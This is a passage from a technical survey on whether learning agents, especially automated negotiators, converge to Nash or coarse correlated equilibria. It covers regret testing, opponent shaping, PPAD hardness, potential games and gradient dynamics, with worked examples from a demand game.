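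Remembering one more round is enough for a single rule to converge with probability one, from any start, in every game with a pure equilibrium, whatever the number of players. A player repeats its action if every player kept the same action over the last two rounds and its own action was a best reply. Otherwise it picks at random. Because all players see the repetition, they check their own payoffs at the same moment, and play stops changing only if every player's action is a best reply.

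This method is slow because it is a form of exhaustive search. In the demand game it takes ten rounds on average, starting with no history. If two players have 200 actions each and only one of the 40,000 combinations is an equilibrium, they have to play it by chance twice in a row, which takes about 1.6 billion rounds.

Hart and Mansour (2007), in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, proved that the communication any uncoupled procedure needs to reach a Nash equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players in the worst case. In a two-party negotiation, however, the number of possible actions is a more immediate concern than the number of players.

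Memory plays a similar role when players exchange quantum states instead of ordinary actions. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong found four simple quantum games that no single memoryless rule can solve. A few bits of memory are enough for any finite set of games of this type, but no finite memory is enough for all of them.

Equilibria in which players randomise are harder to reach. If players choose their policies using only a record of the last R rounds, no rule can make those policies settle close to equilibrium in every game, however large R is. Suppose the seller in the claim-checking game bluffed in all R rounds and the buyer believed every time. If verifying were so expensive that the buyer always preferred to believe, the seller should keep bluffing. In the original game, it should bluff about half the time. The seller has the same payoffs and the same record in both cases, so no rule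 can choose the right policy in both. Such streaks will keep occurring by chance when players randomise.

Players who can store something other than recent play avoid this problem. In Hart and Mas-Colell's construction, players search at random until they repeat a block of K rounds exactly and each player's action frequencies in that block are nearly a best reply to the others'. They then store those frequencies and use them as their policies forever. For any desired accuracy and any known limit on the size of the payoffs, a single rule of this kind reaches an approximate equilibrium in every game. But the players have then stopped learning, so if one side's values changed later, neither side would respond.

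The search also doesn't select for good outcomes. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that it is more likely to find equilibria with more randomisation, because more sequences of play match them. In the demand game with blocks of three rounds, eleven pairs of blocks pass a strict test. Nine match the randomised equilibrium, in which one deal in nine breaks down, and the other two match the unequal deals.

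### Searching without seeing the opponent

Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, designed a search for a player who sees only its own payoffs and may not even know that it has an opponent:

1. Keep one policy for a long test period.
2. In a small, randomly chosen share of the rounds, ignore the policy and try an action at random.
3. At the end, compare the average payoff of each action in those trials with the average payoff of the policy.
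4. If some action did better by more than a set tolerance, draw a new policy at random. Otherwise keep the old one.

If two players follow this procedure with suitable settings in a finite game, then after enough time they have a high probability of being close to equilibrium at any given moment. They find a near-equilibrium by chance and stay there for a long time because little prompts them to change. Neither player knows they have reached it, and an unlucky test eventually makes them search again, so their policies never settle permanently.

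A single group of settings may not work for every game. Foster and Young's proof excludes games in which a player has an action that falls just short of being as good as every other action, whatever the opponent does. A second version of the procedure tightens the settings over time, and its policies converge in probability to the set of Nash equilibria in every finite two-player game. Germano and Lugosi modified the procedure so that policies converge with probability one. *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing*, the published version of their work, covers games with any number of players as long as the payoffs contain no special coincidences.

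These guarantees hold from any starting point, but they require tests that are far too long to use. For a game with two actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, Foster and Young's formula gives a length of about 7 × 10^17 rounds for a single test if play is to be within 0.1 of equilibrium at least 90% of the time. At a billion rounds a second, that would take about 20 years, and the players may need many tests. Shorter tests may work well in practice, since the formula's length is sufficient but not necessary. The procedure does need little memory, since a player with two actions has to keep track of only seven numbers.

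### Adding internal states

Another option is to keep smooth, deterministic learning but give each player extra internal variables, such as a forecast of its payoffs. The 2003 theorem then doesn't apply, because the current policies alone no longer determine how the policies change.

Forecasting can stabilise Jordan's ring. In the example above, each player reacted to the next player's current deviation, and the cycles widened. If each player instead extrapolates from the current rate of change and reacts to the deviation it expects a time h from now, the cycles shrink when h is greater than 0.5. The players still know nothing about each other's payoffs.

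Toonsi and Shamma (2026) generalise this idea in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*. They consider equilibria in which every player uses all its actions with positive probability. If such an equilibrium is isolated and meets a mild regularity condition, some rule with internal variables makes it stable. The same rule also works for games with slightly different payoffs. Players who start close enough approach the equilibrium exponentially fast. The theorem does not cover players who start far away, and two negotiators who have never met have no particular reason to start nearby.

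No single rule of this kind works for every game. Toonsi and Shamma constructed two four-player games that use the same payoff matrices but match the players differently. In one, each player's payoff depends on the next player in a ring, and in the other, the players form two separate pairs. Stability requires a certain determinant to have a particular sign, and changing the matching reverses that sign. Any rule that stabilises the randomised equilibrium in one game therefore fails in the other. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs during play, but whoever designs their rules has to know roughly which game they will face.

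Some equilibria can also be reached only by players with internal variables that are unstable on their own. Such a player may fail to find the best reply even to an opponent whose policy has settled, and so lose the property that Bowling and Veloso called rationality. Giving up this property to reach equilibrium seems unwise for a negotiator that will meet many different opponents.

### Using the opponent's payoffs

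Jakob Foerster and colleagues took a different approach in 2017 with LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness". A LOLA player assumes its opponent is about to take a small learning step in whichever direction raises the opponent's own payoff, and chooses its own update partly to influence that step. Researchers call this opponent shaping. LOLA requires the opponent's payoffs, or an estimate of them, and the size of the opponent's learning step.

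In the demand game, let p and q be the probabilities that A and B play soft. A's average payoff is 4p + 6(1 − p)q, so an ordinary gradient learner in A's position changes p at the rate 4 − 6q. Likewise, B changes q at the rate 4 − 6p. If B's step size is η, raising p by a small amount reduces B's next step by 6η times that amount, and a unit of q is worth 6(1 − p) to A. A LOLA player therefore changes p at the rate

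4 − 6q − 36η(1 − p).

The last term always pushes A toward harder demands, because B learns to be soft when A is hard. Suppose η = 0.05 and both players start at 0.6. An ordinary learner would become softer, at a rate of 0.4, but the LOLA player becomes harder, at a rate of −0.32. If only A uses LOLA, play moves to A being hard and B being soft, and A gets 6.

If both players use LOLA from the same starting point, both begin to play hard more often. They settle at playing soft 52% of the time, with 23% of negotiations breaking down and an average payoff of 3.6 each. This is not an equilibrium, since either could get 4 by always playing soft. It isn't stable either, because any small difference between the players grows until one of them yields. Each player updates by predicting that the other will learn in the ordinary way, which is wrong because both use LOLA.

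LOLA did much better in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two LOLA players learned to cooperate by playing something close to Tit for Tat, while ordinary gradient learners mostly defected. But it has no general convergence guarantee. In 2019, Alistair Letcher and colleagues described similar overconfidence in another game and proposed a corrected method, Stable Opponent Shaping, which converges if it starts near a stable resting point. That guarantee is also local, and it depends on knowing payoffs that negotiators usually try to hide. A player who knew all the payoffs could calculate an equilibrium directly, although the calculation can be intractable.

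### Which randomised equilibria learners can approach

So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, ask which equilibria uncoupled learners can approach, instead of looking for a rule that reaches every equilibrium. They also accept a weaker kind of stability, in which players who start near an equilibrium stay near it but need not move closer. They call an equilibrium "uniformly stable" if, roughly, this holds across a broad class of rules by which players pursue their own payoffs.

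So and Ma prove that a uniformly stable equilibrium with full randomisation is locally weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no small change in the players' policies would make everyone strictly better off. The result holds only "up to strategic equivalence", that is, after removing the part of each player's payoff that the player's own policy cannot affect. The learning rules they study ignore that part anyway.

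The randomised equilibrium of the demand game fails this test. If p = 2/3 + u and q = 2/3 + v, each player's payoff after the removal is −6uv, so both gain if one becomes harder and the other softer. The equilibrium is therefore not uniformly stable, and for some learning rules in So and Ma's class, no learning rate makes the players settle there. Ordinary gradient learners also leave it after almost any disturbance and move to one of the unequal deals. This increases the total payoff, because the randomised equilibrium wastes a fifth of the 10 available, but it does not make the division fair.

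So and Ma also prove a convergence result for players who gradually move toward a slightly randomised best reply. If they start close enough to a uniformly stable equilibrium and use suitable settings, their distance from it shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, so halving the distance takes four times as many rounds.

The test doesn't show that learners avoid every bargaining equilibrium that wastes surplus. In the claim-checking game, let u and v be the deviations of the bluffing and verifying rates from equilibrium. After the removal, the payoffs are −5uv for the seller and 2uv for the buyer. One side gains exactly when the other loses, so the equilibrium passes the test. Yet if the seller bluffed only 10% of the time and the buyer always believed it, the seller would average 3.2 instead of 3, and the buyer 2.8 instead of 2. The test misses this improvement because it leaves out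 what the seller gains from the buyer's trust and what the buyer gains from the seller's honesty.

The result also does not apply to equilibria in which each player has a single best action. These can be stable and still bad for everyone, as mutual defection is in the prisoner's dilemma. If each negotiator gains by exaggerating its costs whatever the other does, both can learn to exaggerate and keep doing so, even if both would be better off reporting their costs honestly.

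## Computational hardness and the weaker equilibria that can be learned

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem would not apply to two negotiators who revealed all their payoffs to each other, because their learning rules would no longer be uncoupled. They would still have to find a Nash equilibrium, and no known method does that quickly in every general-sum game.

### Why finding an equilibrium is hard

In a zero-sum matrix game, the row player wants the largest expected payoff v that a mixed strategy can guarantee against every column. In the earlier two-by-two example, this means maximising v subject to 3p − 1 ≥ v and 1 − 2p ≥ v. This is a linear program because the goal and constraints are linear. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the payoff table.

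A general-sum equilibrium adds the condition that, for each action, either the player never uses it or no other action earns more. If we knew which actions each player uses, the remaining conditions would again be linear. But two players with n actions each have (2^n − 1)² possible combinations of used actions, which is 9 for two actions and about a trillion for twenty.

Computer scientists use a class called PPAD to describe how hard it is to find an equilibrium. They usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-hard, but that theory is built around yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes. PPAD is defined by a search problem that can be pictured as a huge set of rooms, each with at most one door in and one door out, and a short program that works out which rooms any given room connects to. The search starts in a room with a way out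 but no way in. The path from there can never loop back on itself, so it must end somewhere, and the task is to find a dead end. Following the path could take too long, because with 100-digit binary room numbers it could pass through 10^30 rooms. PPAD contains every search problem that a computer can efficiently translate into this one. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it.

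Chen and Deng proved in *Settling the Complexity of 2-Player Nash-Equilibrium* that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would therefore yield one for every problem in PPAD, which most researchers doubt is possible. The usual proof that equilibria exist doesn't provide a fast method either. It relies on Brouwer's theorem that every continuous map of a solid shape without holes into itself leaves some point fixed. Farina notes in *PPAD-completeness of Nash equilibria (Part I)* that nobody knows a proof that avoids this theorem. Repeatedly applying a Brouwer map may not converge to a fixed point, unlike repeatedly applying Shapley's contraction.

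This hardness limits every learning rule, coupled or not. If a rule needed little computation per round and came very close to equilibrium within a polynomial number of rounds in every two-player game, one computer could simulate both players and quickly find a near-equilibrium, so P would equal PPAD.

Rough approximations are easier to compute. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) gives a polynomial-time method for finding strategies from which neither player can gain more than about 31% of the payoff range by switching, down from the earlier barrier of a third. Soft against soft in the demand game counts as an approximate equilibrium by the one-third standard, since each side could gain 2 out of a possible 6.

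It is less clear how hard the accuracies in between are to reach. One lower bound for two-player games assumes a PPAD version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain hard problems take to solve. In October 2026, OpenAI said its models had proved the original hypothesis false (Moon, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, 2026). That makes the PPAD version look less safe, though PPAD-completeness does not depend on either hypothesis.

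These results describe the worst case as games grow. Anyone can solve the demand game by hand, and a particular negotiation may have structure that makes it easy. But the problem remains PPAD-hard even after random noise is added to the payoffs, so the hard cases are not just rare coincidences.

### A game whose equilibria form a loop

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved a different kind of limit, which ignores computing time and lets the players know everything about the game. They consider any continuous, deterministic rule that takes the players' current policies to their next ones and never moves them away from an equilibrium. Their example has three actions per player:

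| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Middle** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Top-left, top-right, middle-right, middle-centre, bottom-centre and bottom-left are all equilibria. At each step through this sequence, and from bottom-left back to top-left, only one player changes action, and that player is indifferent between the two actions. Every mixture between neighbouring equilibria is therefore also an equilibrium, and together they form a closed loop.

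Milionis and colleagues define a rule as convergent if some continuous measure of distance from equilibrium falls at every step until the players reach an equilibrium. The measure must also have the same value at all equilibria that are connected to each other, as those in the game above are. No rule meets this definition in that game.

*Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the argument. If such a rule existed, running it long enough would squeeze all possible policies into a thin tube around the loop without moving the loop. The full set of policies has no holes, so the loop can shrink to a point inside it. Applying the rule to every stage of that shrinking would then shrink the loop to a point inside the tube. That is impossible, just as a string running all the way round the inside of a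 tyre cannot shrink to a point without leaving the tyre.

The proof needs ties in the payoffs, which make the game degenerate, meaning that some policy using k actions has more than k best replies. Against centre alone, for instance, all three rows earn 0. Randomly chosen payoffs almost never produce a degenerate game. A non-degenerate game has an odd number of separate equilibria, as the demand game does, so there is no loop.

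The strict definition of convergence also matters. Suppose the players head for top-left from wherever they are, stopping if they meet another equilibrium on the way. They always reach an equilibrium, but players who start just beside middle-centre cross to top-left. The measure cannot keep falling along that route because it must have the same value at middle-centre and top-left. The definition rules out this behaviour, in which a tiny disturbance at one equilibrium sends the players to a distant one.

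Milionis and colleagues extend the theorem to approximate equilibria, and this version also covers games with slightly different payoffs and no exact ties. However, it assumes players stop once neither can gain more than a set amount, and a learner would have no reason to stop there. Neither version covers rules that use chance.

The ties that make a game "degenerate" are common in bargaining. If a negotiation is written as a table of complete strategies, two strategies that differ only in round 3 earn the same payoff whenever the talks end in round 1. Such ties don't necessarily create a loop of equilibria, so the theorem may still not apply.

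Soleymani and colleagues found a similar loop in a zero-sum game where each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1 and the payoff is quadratic. The target is a weaker equilibrium, where neither player can improve their payoff to first order with a small change. This does not contradict the earlier zero-sum proofs, which assume that players adjust action probabilities directly. But agents that adjust the weights of a neural network could loop too, because their payoffs can also lack the curvature those proofs require.

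### Rules that converge but cost too much to follow

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras argue in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) that the real obstacle in non-degenerate games is computation. They describe two families of rules that converge from every starting point in every such game.

In Type 1, the players pick one equilibrium and move straight toward it. Type 2 uses every equilibrium, lined up in some direction, with a wall through every second one. On a wall, the players move toward that wall's equilibrium. Between walls, they start out in nearly the same direction and gradually turn toward the equilibrium on their side.

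The three equilibria of the demand game can be ordered by how much softer A is than B. The randomised equilibrium is in the middle, and its wall is the set of policies in which both sides are equally soft. Players who start on the wall end up playing soft two thirds of the time, and all others reach one of the unequal deals.

Both families share the flaw that someone must know where the equilibria are before the players can take a single step. Biggar and colleagues made this precise by showing how to find an equilibrium from one step. A Type 1 step gives a starting point and a direction, and the equilibrium lies somewhere on the line they define. If both players in the demand game move from 0.5 to 0.51, the equilibrium must have equal probabilities, so it can only be the one at 2/3. A single number describes a position on the line, so in any two-player game each equilibrium condition becomes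 an inequality of at most second degree in that number, and these inequalities can be solved quickly. If one step could be computed quickly, an equilibrium could therefore be found quickly too, and P would equal PPAD.

One Type 2 step from a random point shows whether the game has more than one equilibrium. The step points straight at the equilibrium if there is only one, and almost certainly points at none of them if there are more. Telling these cases apart is NP-hard, so if Type 2 steps could be computed quickly, every problem in NP would have a fast randomised algorithm.

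Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if some rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game and each of its steps takes polynomial time, then P = PPAD. This is hard to prove because the rule might need exponentially many steps, so running it might not find an equilibrium in polynomial time. They proved a partial result for rules with an easily computed measure of progress. Such a measure would turn the search for an equilibrium into a hill-climbing problem, which would make PPAD equal to CLS, a class that most researchers believe is smaller.

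Biggar and colleagues also show why a full proof may be hard to find. In the two arguments above, a questioner treats the rule as a black box, requesting steps and looking for an equilibrium in the answers. An adversary can answer every request with a tiny step of a standard rule that anyone can compute, and if P ≠ PPAD, it can always construct a convergent rule that fits those answers. The questioner then learns nothing it could not have computed itself, so a full proof needs another method.

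The conjecture still appears to be open, since Soleymani and colleagues mentioned no resolution when they discussed the paper in November 2026. Whether P equals PPAD is also open. A proof that they differ would show that P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, computers could quickly find any solution they can quickly check, including an equilibrium. P versus NP was unsolved on November 29, 2026, when GeekRadar's *AI agents are tackling P versus NP* (2026) described a public project in which AI agents search for a proof.

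### What no-regret learners reach

A player's regret is how much more the best fixed action would have earned, on average per round, than the actions the player chose. No-regret algorithms drive it to zero or below against any opponent. If two players both have regret of at most ε after T rounds, neither could have gained more than ε per round by playing one fixed action against the other's recorded actions. The distribution of their joint actions over those rounds is therefore an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in any game.

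The method is uncoupled and needs relatively few rounds. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) uses an algorithm that receives only its own rewards as feedback. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its average regret after T rounds with B actions shrinks like √(B/T). With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, that is 0.01 after 20,000 rounds, whereas Foster and Young's formula requires about 7 × 10^17 rounds for a single test.

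But the guarantee applies only to the average. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists cases in which the guarantee holds while day-to-day play cycles forever or is chaotic.

Regret is also calculated without accounting for how the opponent would have reacted to different play. If two learners take turns demanding 6, each averages 5 and has no regret, for the same reason that the coin arrangement was a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who kept demanding 6 might have taught the other to stop doing so, and earned close to 6. Zero regret therefore doesn't show that a negotiator bargained well against an opponent that was learning from it.

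### How little the weaker equilibrium promises

In the demand game, a coarse correlated equilibrium must give each player an average payoff at least as high as both what always playing soft would earn and what always playing hard would earn. Each unequal deal must therefore occur at least twice as often as breakdown and at least half as often as both players playing soft. This limits breakdown to at most a fifth of the rounds. The equilibrium guarantees each player an average payoff of 4, which they could have secured without learning by always playing soft.

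Allowing one more demand makes the weakness plainer. Suppose either side may also demand 3, which is never sensible, because a demand of 4 succeeds whenever a demand of 3 does and pays 1 more. Now let a visible coin decide each round who demands 3 and who demands 6. Each side averages 4.5. The fixed alternatives earn:

| Fixed demand | Against an opponent demanding 3 | Against an opponent demanding 6 | Average |
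|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

No fixed demand beats 4.5, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Yet in every round, one side could make a different demand that is certain to earn it more, and a tenth of the money goes unclaimed.

The arrangement is stable because a player who deviates must stop using the coin altogether. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because the side told to demand 3 would switch to 4. Garrido-Merchán warns that people often say no-regret self-play reaches correlated equilibria, when it is guaranteed to reach only the coarse kind. Most common no-regret algorithms would gradually stop demanding 3, but this results from how those algorithms work, and the no-regret property alone does not guarantee it.

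### Negotiations with several rounds

V-learning, which Chi Jin and colleagues introduced in 2021, extends no-regret learning to stochastic games that end after a fixed number of rounds. Each player runs a separate no-regret algorithm for every state and round. Each algorithm learns from the immediate reward plus the player's current estimate of the next state's value. A player doesn't need a table of joint actions, so the memory it needs grows with the number of its own actions but not with the number of its opponent's.

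The learned policy is awkward to use. Before playing, the agents draw a past training episode at random. In each round, they draw an earlier visit to the current state, copy the policies they used then, and continue from that episode. Both agents must make the same draws. Their behavior depends on the round and earlier draws as well as the current state, so the policy is neither stationary nor Markov.

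Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved that even a simpler kind of equilibrium, the stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, is PPAD-hard to find. In this equilibrium, a single distribution over joint actions applies whenever the players visit a state. Finding an approximate one is also PPAD-hard, even with a discount factor of 1/2 and two players who take turns, as they do in alternating-offers bargaining.

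When players take turns, a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is as hard to find as a stationary Nash equilibrium, because the two are effectively the same. Only one player's action matters in each state, so there is no other action to correlate it with, and a stationary policy cannot use a random draw from one state to coordinate actions in later ones. Daskalakis and colleagues showed that these equilibria are hard to find by building games that imitate circuits. The probability of an action in one state represents a number, and the rewards and transitions force probabilities in other states to equal, for example, the sum of two such numbers. Finding an equilibrium then means finding values that satisfy the whole circuit.

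This version of the result requires that no player can gain by changing strategy, whatever state the game is in. If the players need only be in equilibrium from the start of the game, the proof of hardness at a fixed accuracy depended on the PCP for PPAD conjecture, which says roughly that it is hard to satisfy even most of a circuit's gates. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since announced a proof of the conjecture, but still treats it as an assumption.

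Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* that the problem is also PPAD-complete without turn-taking, when both players affect the rewards but only one controls which state comes next. A buyer who alone decides whether talks continue would have that kind of control. The equilibria in these games can involve real correlation, so the hardness does not come only from hidden Nash equilibria.

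These are again worst cases. Rubinstein's model also has turns and no deadline, and its equilibrium is a one-line formula.

With a deadline, players who both know all the payoffs can solve the last round and work backward. Daskalakis and colleagues also give a learning algorithm, SPoCMAR, for players who start without knowing the payoffs or transitions. It finds a coarse correlated equilibrium whose policies depend only on the state and the round number. When players take turns, this is also a Nash equilibrium, so two agents with fixed preferences and a deadline can learn one in polynomial time.

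The guarantee has three limitations. Both agents must run the same algorithm in step and share random numbers. The bound on the number of practice negotiations grows with the tenth power of the number of rounds. For 40 rounds, 200 possible deals and an accuracy of 0.1, it is about 10^28, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee also covers play only from the start of the negotiation, so it allows empty threats. A seller whose true limit is 60 might refuse anything below 90, even in the last round, and a buyer who believes this does best to pay 90. Many other prices would be equilibria for the same reason.

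### Who supplies the correlation

While no-regret learners are still playing each other, they need no outside signal to correlate their actions, because each reacts to the same past rounds. Once a company stops training and deploys its agent, both agents would need the same training record and a shared random number to select which past round to copy in order to reproduce the equilibrium. V-learning needs this in every negotiation, and SPoCMAR assumes shared randomness during training as well.

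Farina and colleagues show that, in games where one player controls the transitions, sharing a single random number drawn before play begins is enough to make a coarse correlated equilibrium easy to find with no-regret learning. Without the shared number, finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard.

A marketplace that ran both the buyer's and the seller's agents could draw the number and make the agents follow it. Rival companies could take the number from a public lottery draw, but the draw couldn't make their agents follow it. An agent that saw from the draw that it was supposed to demand 3 would demand 4 instead.

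## Other classes of games with proofs, and whether negotiation belongs to them

Learners also provably reach a Nash equilibrium in several classes of games that are not zero-sum. The demand game belongs to some of these classes, so its players need not cycle forever. It is harder to determine which of the two unequal deals they will reach.

### Potential games

In an identical-interest game, all players receive the same reward. If they improve their actions one at a time, that reward rises with every change. A finite game has finitely many outcomes, so the improvements must stop, and they can only stop at a Nash equilibrium.

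Potential games extend this argument to players with different payoffs. A potential is a function that changes by exactly as much as the payoff of any player who changes its action alone. The demand game has one:

| | Other side soft | Other side hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft** | 0 | 2 |
| **Hard** | 2 | −2 |

Switching from soft to hard against a soft opponent raises a player's payoff from 4 to 6 and the potential from 0 to 2. Against a hard opponent, the same switch lowers the payoff and the potential by 4 each. Players who take turns improving their own payoffs therefore end at one of the unequal deals. The first to move gets 6 if both start soft and 4 if both start hard.

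If each side has more possible demands, such as any whole number from 1 to 9, the improvements still end, but they can end at more outcomes. This game has no exact potential, but the product of the two payoffs is an ordinal potential. It rises whenever a player's own change raises its payoff, though not by the same amount. Players who improve one at a time can stop at any exact division of the 10, from 1–9 to 9–1. If both open with 9 and A gives way first, A's best reply is to demand 1, and play stops at 1–9. John Nash's bargaining solution of 1950 selects the division with the largest product, which is 5–5, but these learners have no particular tendency to reach it.

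A potential also does not measure how well the players do together. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is highest when both defect.

Even players with identical interests can settle on a bad deal. In the earlier negotiation over price and delivery, both parties got 0.8 if each won the issue it cared about more, and 0.2 if each won the other issue. Suppose each party claims one issue, and the talks fail if both claim the same one. The 0.2 deal is then an equilibrium too, because a party that switched alone would get nothing. Two gradient learners with equal, small steps reach the 0.2 deal if their starting probabilities of claiming the issue they care about more add up to less than 0.4. That happens 8% of the time if each starting probability is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

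### Policy gradients in potential games

Players who improve simultaneously can overshoot, as when both sides of the demand game keep switching together, but small steps prevent this. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) extends the definition of a potential game to stochastic games by requiring the potential to track each player's expected discounted reward when that player alone changes its policy. A small policy change in the direction that raises a player's own reward therefore also raises the potential, and the potential still rises when all players take such steps at once.

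When the other players' policies are fixed, each player faces a Markov decision process. If play reaches every state often enough, a policy that no small change can improve is a best response. So if learning stops at a point where no player can improve by making a small change to their own policy, that point is a Nash equilibrium.

To get within ε of equilibrium, the players need a number of updates proportional to 1/ε² with exact gradients, or 1/ε⁶ if they estimate gradients from their own rewards. At least one pair of policies along the way is guaranteed to be that close, but it may not be the last pair.

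Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, reduced the number of samples to order 1/ε⁵ for a method that can handle infinitely many states. They also identified independent gradient methods that converge in both zero-sum and cooperative stochastic games, without the players knowing which kind they are in. Most negotiations lie between these two extremes, which limits the result's use to a negotiator who cannot tell how far its interests conflict with the other side's. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves convergence for a variant that rescales each step according to how much it changes the action probabilities, and that was much faster than the ordinary method in the paper's experiments.

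The actor-dual-critic method of Donmez and colleagues also covers identical-interest stochastic games. In these games, equilibria can have different values, and value updates may not be a contraction.

### Why several rounds can destroy the potential

A stochastic game can be a potential game in every state without being one overall. In an example from Leonardos and colleagues, A earns 2 a round in one state and B earns 2 a round in the other. Each player picks 0 or 1, and the state changes if their picks differ. The picks never affect the immediate reward, so each state is trivially a potential game. But whoever is earning wants the picks to match and the other player wants them to differ, so the players are playing matching pennies over who will earn next.

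Every Markov potential game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. This game has no such equilibrium, so it is not a Markov potential game. The turn-taking games of Zinkevich and colleagues also lack such an equilibrium, even though each state is a potential game on its own because only one player has a choice there.

Leonardos and colleagues show that a game with multiple states has a potential if every state is a potential game and the players' actions do not affect which state comes next. A series of separate demand games meets this condition if the agents ignore past rounds. An alternating-offers negotiation does not, because accepting an offer ends the talks. It might still have a potential, but somebody would have to find it. In some games where actions affect the next state, an ordinal potential survives, and the gradient method still converges, though without a known rate.

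### Weakly acyclic games

A game is weakly acyclic if, from every starting point, some sequence of improvements leads to an equilibrium in which no player randomises. Other sequences may cycle. Players can reach such an equilibrium by chance if each dissatisfied player randomly chooses between keeping its action and switching to a better one.

Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues (2024), in *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning*, show why players may need to try worse actions too:

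| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 9, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Players who start in the lower-right block and accept only improvements cycle there forever, with an average payoff of 1.5 each. They can reach the payoff of 9 only if both change strategies, and whoever changes first drops to 0.

Yongacoglu and colleagues therefore let a dissatisfied player try any action, while a player who is already best-responding keeps its own. They call the resulting sequence a satisficing path. A two-player game always has such a path to equilibrium if some equilibrium is strict, meaning that each player would lose by switching alone. If both players are dissatisfied, both can jump straight to the strict equilibrium. If only one is, it can move to its part of that equilibrium. The other player is then either already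 playing its part or dissatisfied, and so free to move there too. Random choices eventually follow such a path, and the players stop changing actions once they reach an equilibrium.

Both unequal deals in the demand game are strict, so the theorem applies. Hart and Mas-Colell's players used the same rule to settle that game in two rounds on average.

A player who sees only its own rewards must first learn whether its policy is a best response. Yongacoglu and colleagues build on a Q-learning method that Arslan and Yüksel published in 2017. Each player keeps a baseline policy for a long phase, experiments occasionally to estimate its Q-values, and changes the baseline only when the phase ends. Each player's environment is fixed during a phase, apart from the opponent's steady experimenting, so the convergence proof for a single learner applies. Two rival companies would have to agree on when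 the phases end, or one company's agent would keep changing its policy while the other's was still estimating its Q-values.

Ties are a bigger obstacle in negotiation. If the talks end in round 1, either side could change its plans for later rounds without changing its payoff, so the equilibrium is not strict. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that strictness for one player is enough, but here the equilibrium is not strict for either player. They also give a three-by-three game with many ties in which players who start from certain points and follow satisficing paths can never reach the only pure-strategy equilibrium.

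### Two players with two actions

In *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, first presented in 2000, Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013) worked out how gradient learners behave in every game with two players and two actions each. Let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second players choose their first action. With very small steps, p changes at the rate uq plus a constant, and q changes at the rate u′p plus a constant. Here u is the sum of the first player's payoffs when both players choose their first action or both choose their second, minus the sum of its payoffs in the other two cells. The second player's payoffs give u′ in the same way.

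The sign of uu′ determines the outcome:

- If it is positive, the policies almost always settle on an equilibrium without randomisation.
- If it is zero, they settle on an equilibrium at the edge of the range of policies.
- If it is negative, they either settle at the edge or circle a randomised equilibrium forever. In the circling case, each player's average payoff still converges to its equilibrium payoff.

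In the demand game, u and u′ are both −6, so their product is 36. The difference between the players' probabilities of playing soft grows exponentially until one of them is always soft. If A starts at 0.51 and B at 0.50, A ends up with 4 and B with 6. The players reach the randomised equilibrium only if their starting probabilities are exactly equal.

The speed of learning also affects how much each side gets. If A and B both start at 0.5 and A takes larger steps, A becomes soft sooner, B responds by becoming hard, and A gets the smaller share. If both start at 0.8, each gains by becoming harder, and the faster learner gets 6.

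In the claim-checking game, u is −5 for the seller and u′ is 2 for the buyer, so the product is −10 and the policies circle. Once the circle repeats, the players average their equilibrium payoffs, 3 for the seller and 2 for the buyer. The seller does better than the 2.75 it averages when both players jump to best replies, but its policy at any given moment may still be easy to exploit.

### Learning fast when losing

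Bowling and Veloso's WoLF, short for "win or learn fast", makes these circles spiral inward. A player counts as winning if its current policy earns more against the opponent's current policy than its equilibrium policy would. It takes small steps when winning and large ones when losing.

When the policies circle, exactly one player is winning at any moment. The winner is moving away from its equilibrium policy and the loser is moving back toward its own, so having the winner take small steps and the loser take large ones brings the policies closer to equilibrium. If the large steps are twice the small ones, each full circle leaves the players at a quarter of their previous distance from equilibrium. Bowling and Veloso proved that two players who both use this rule with very small steps converge in every two-player, two-action game.

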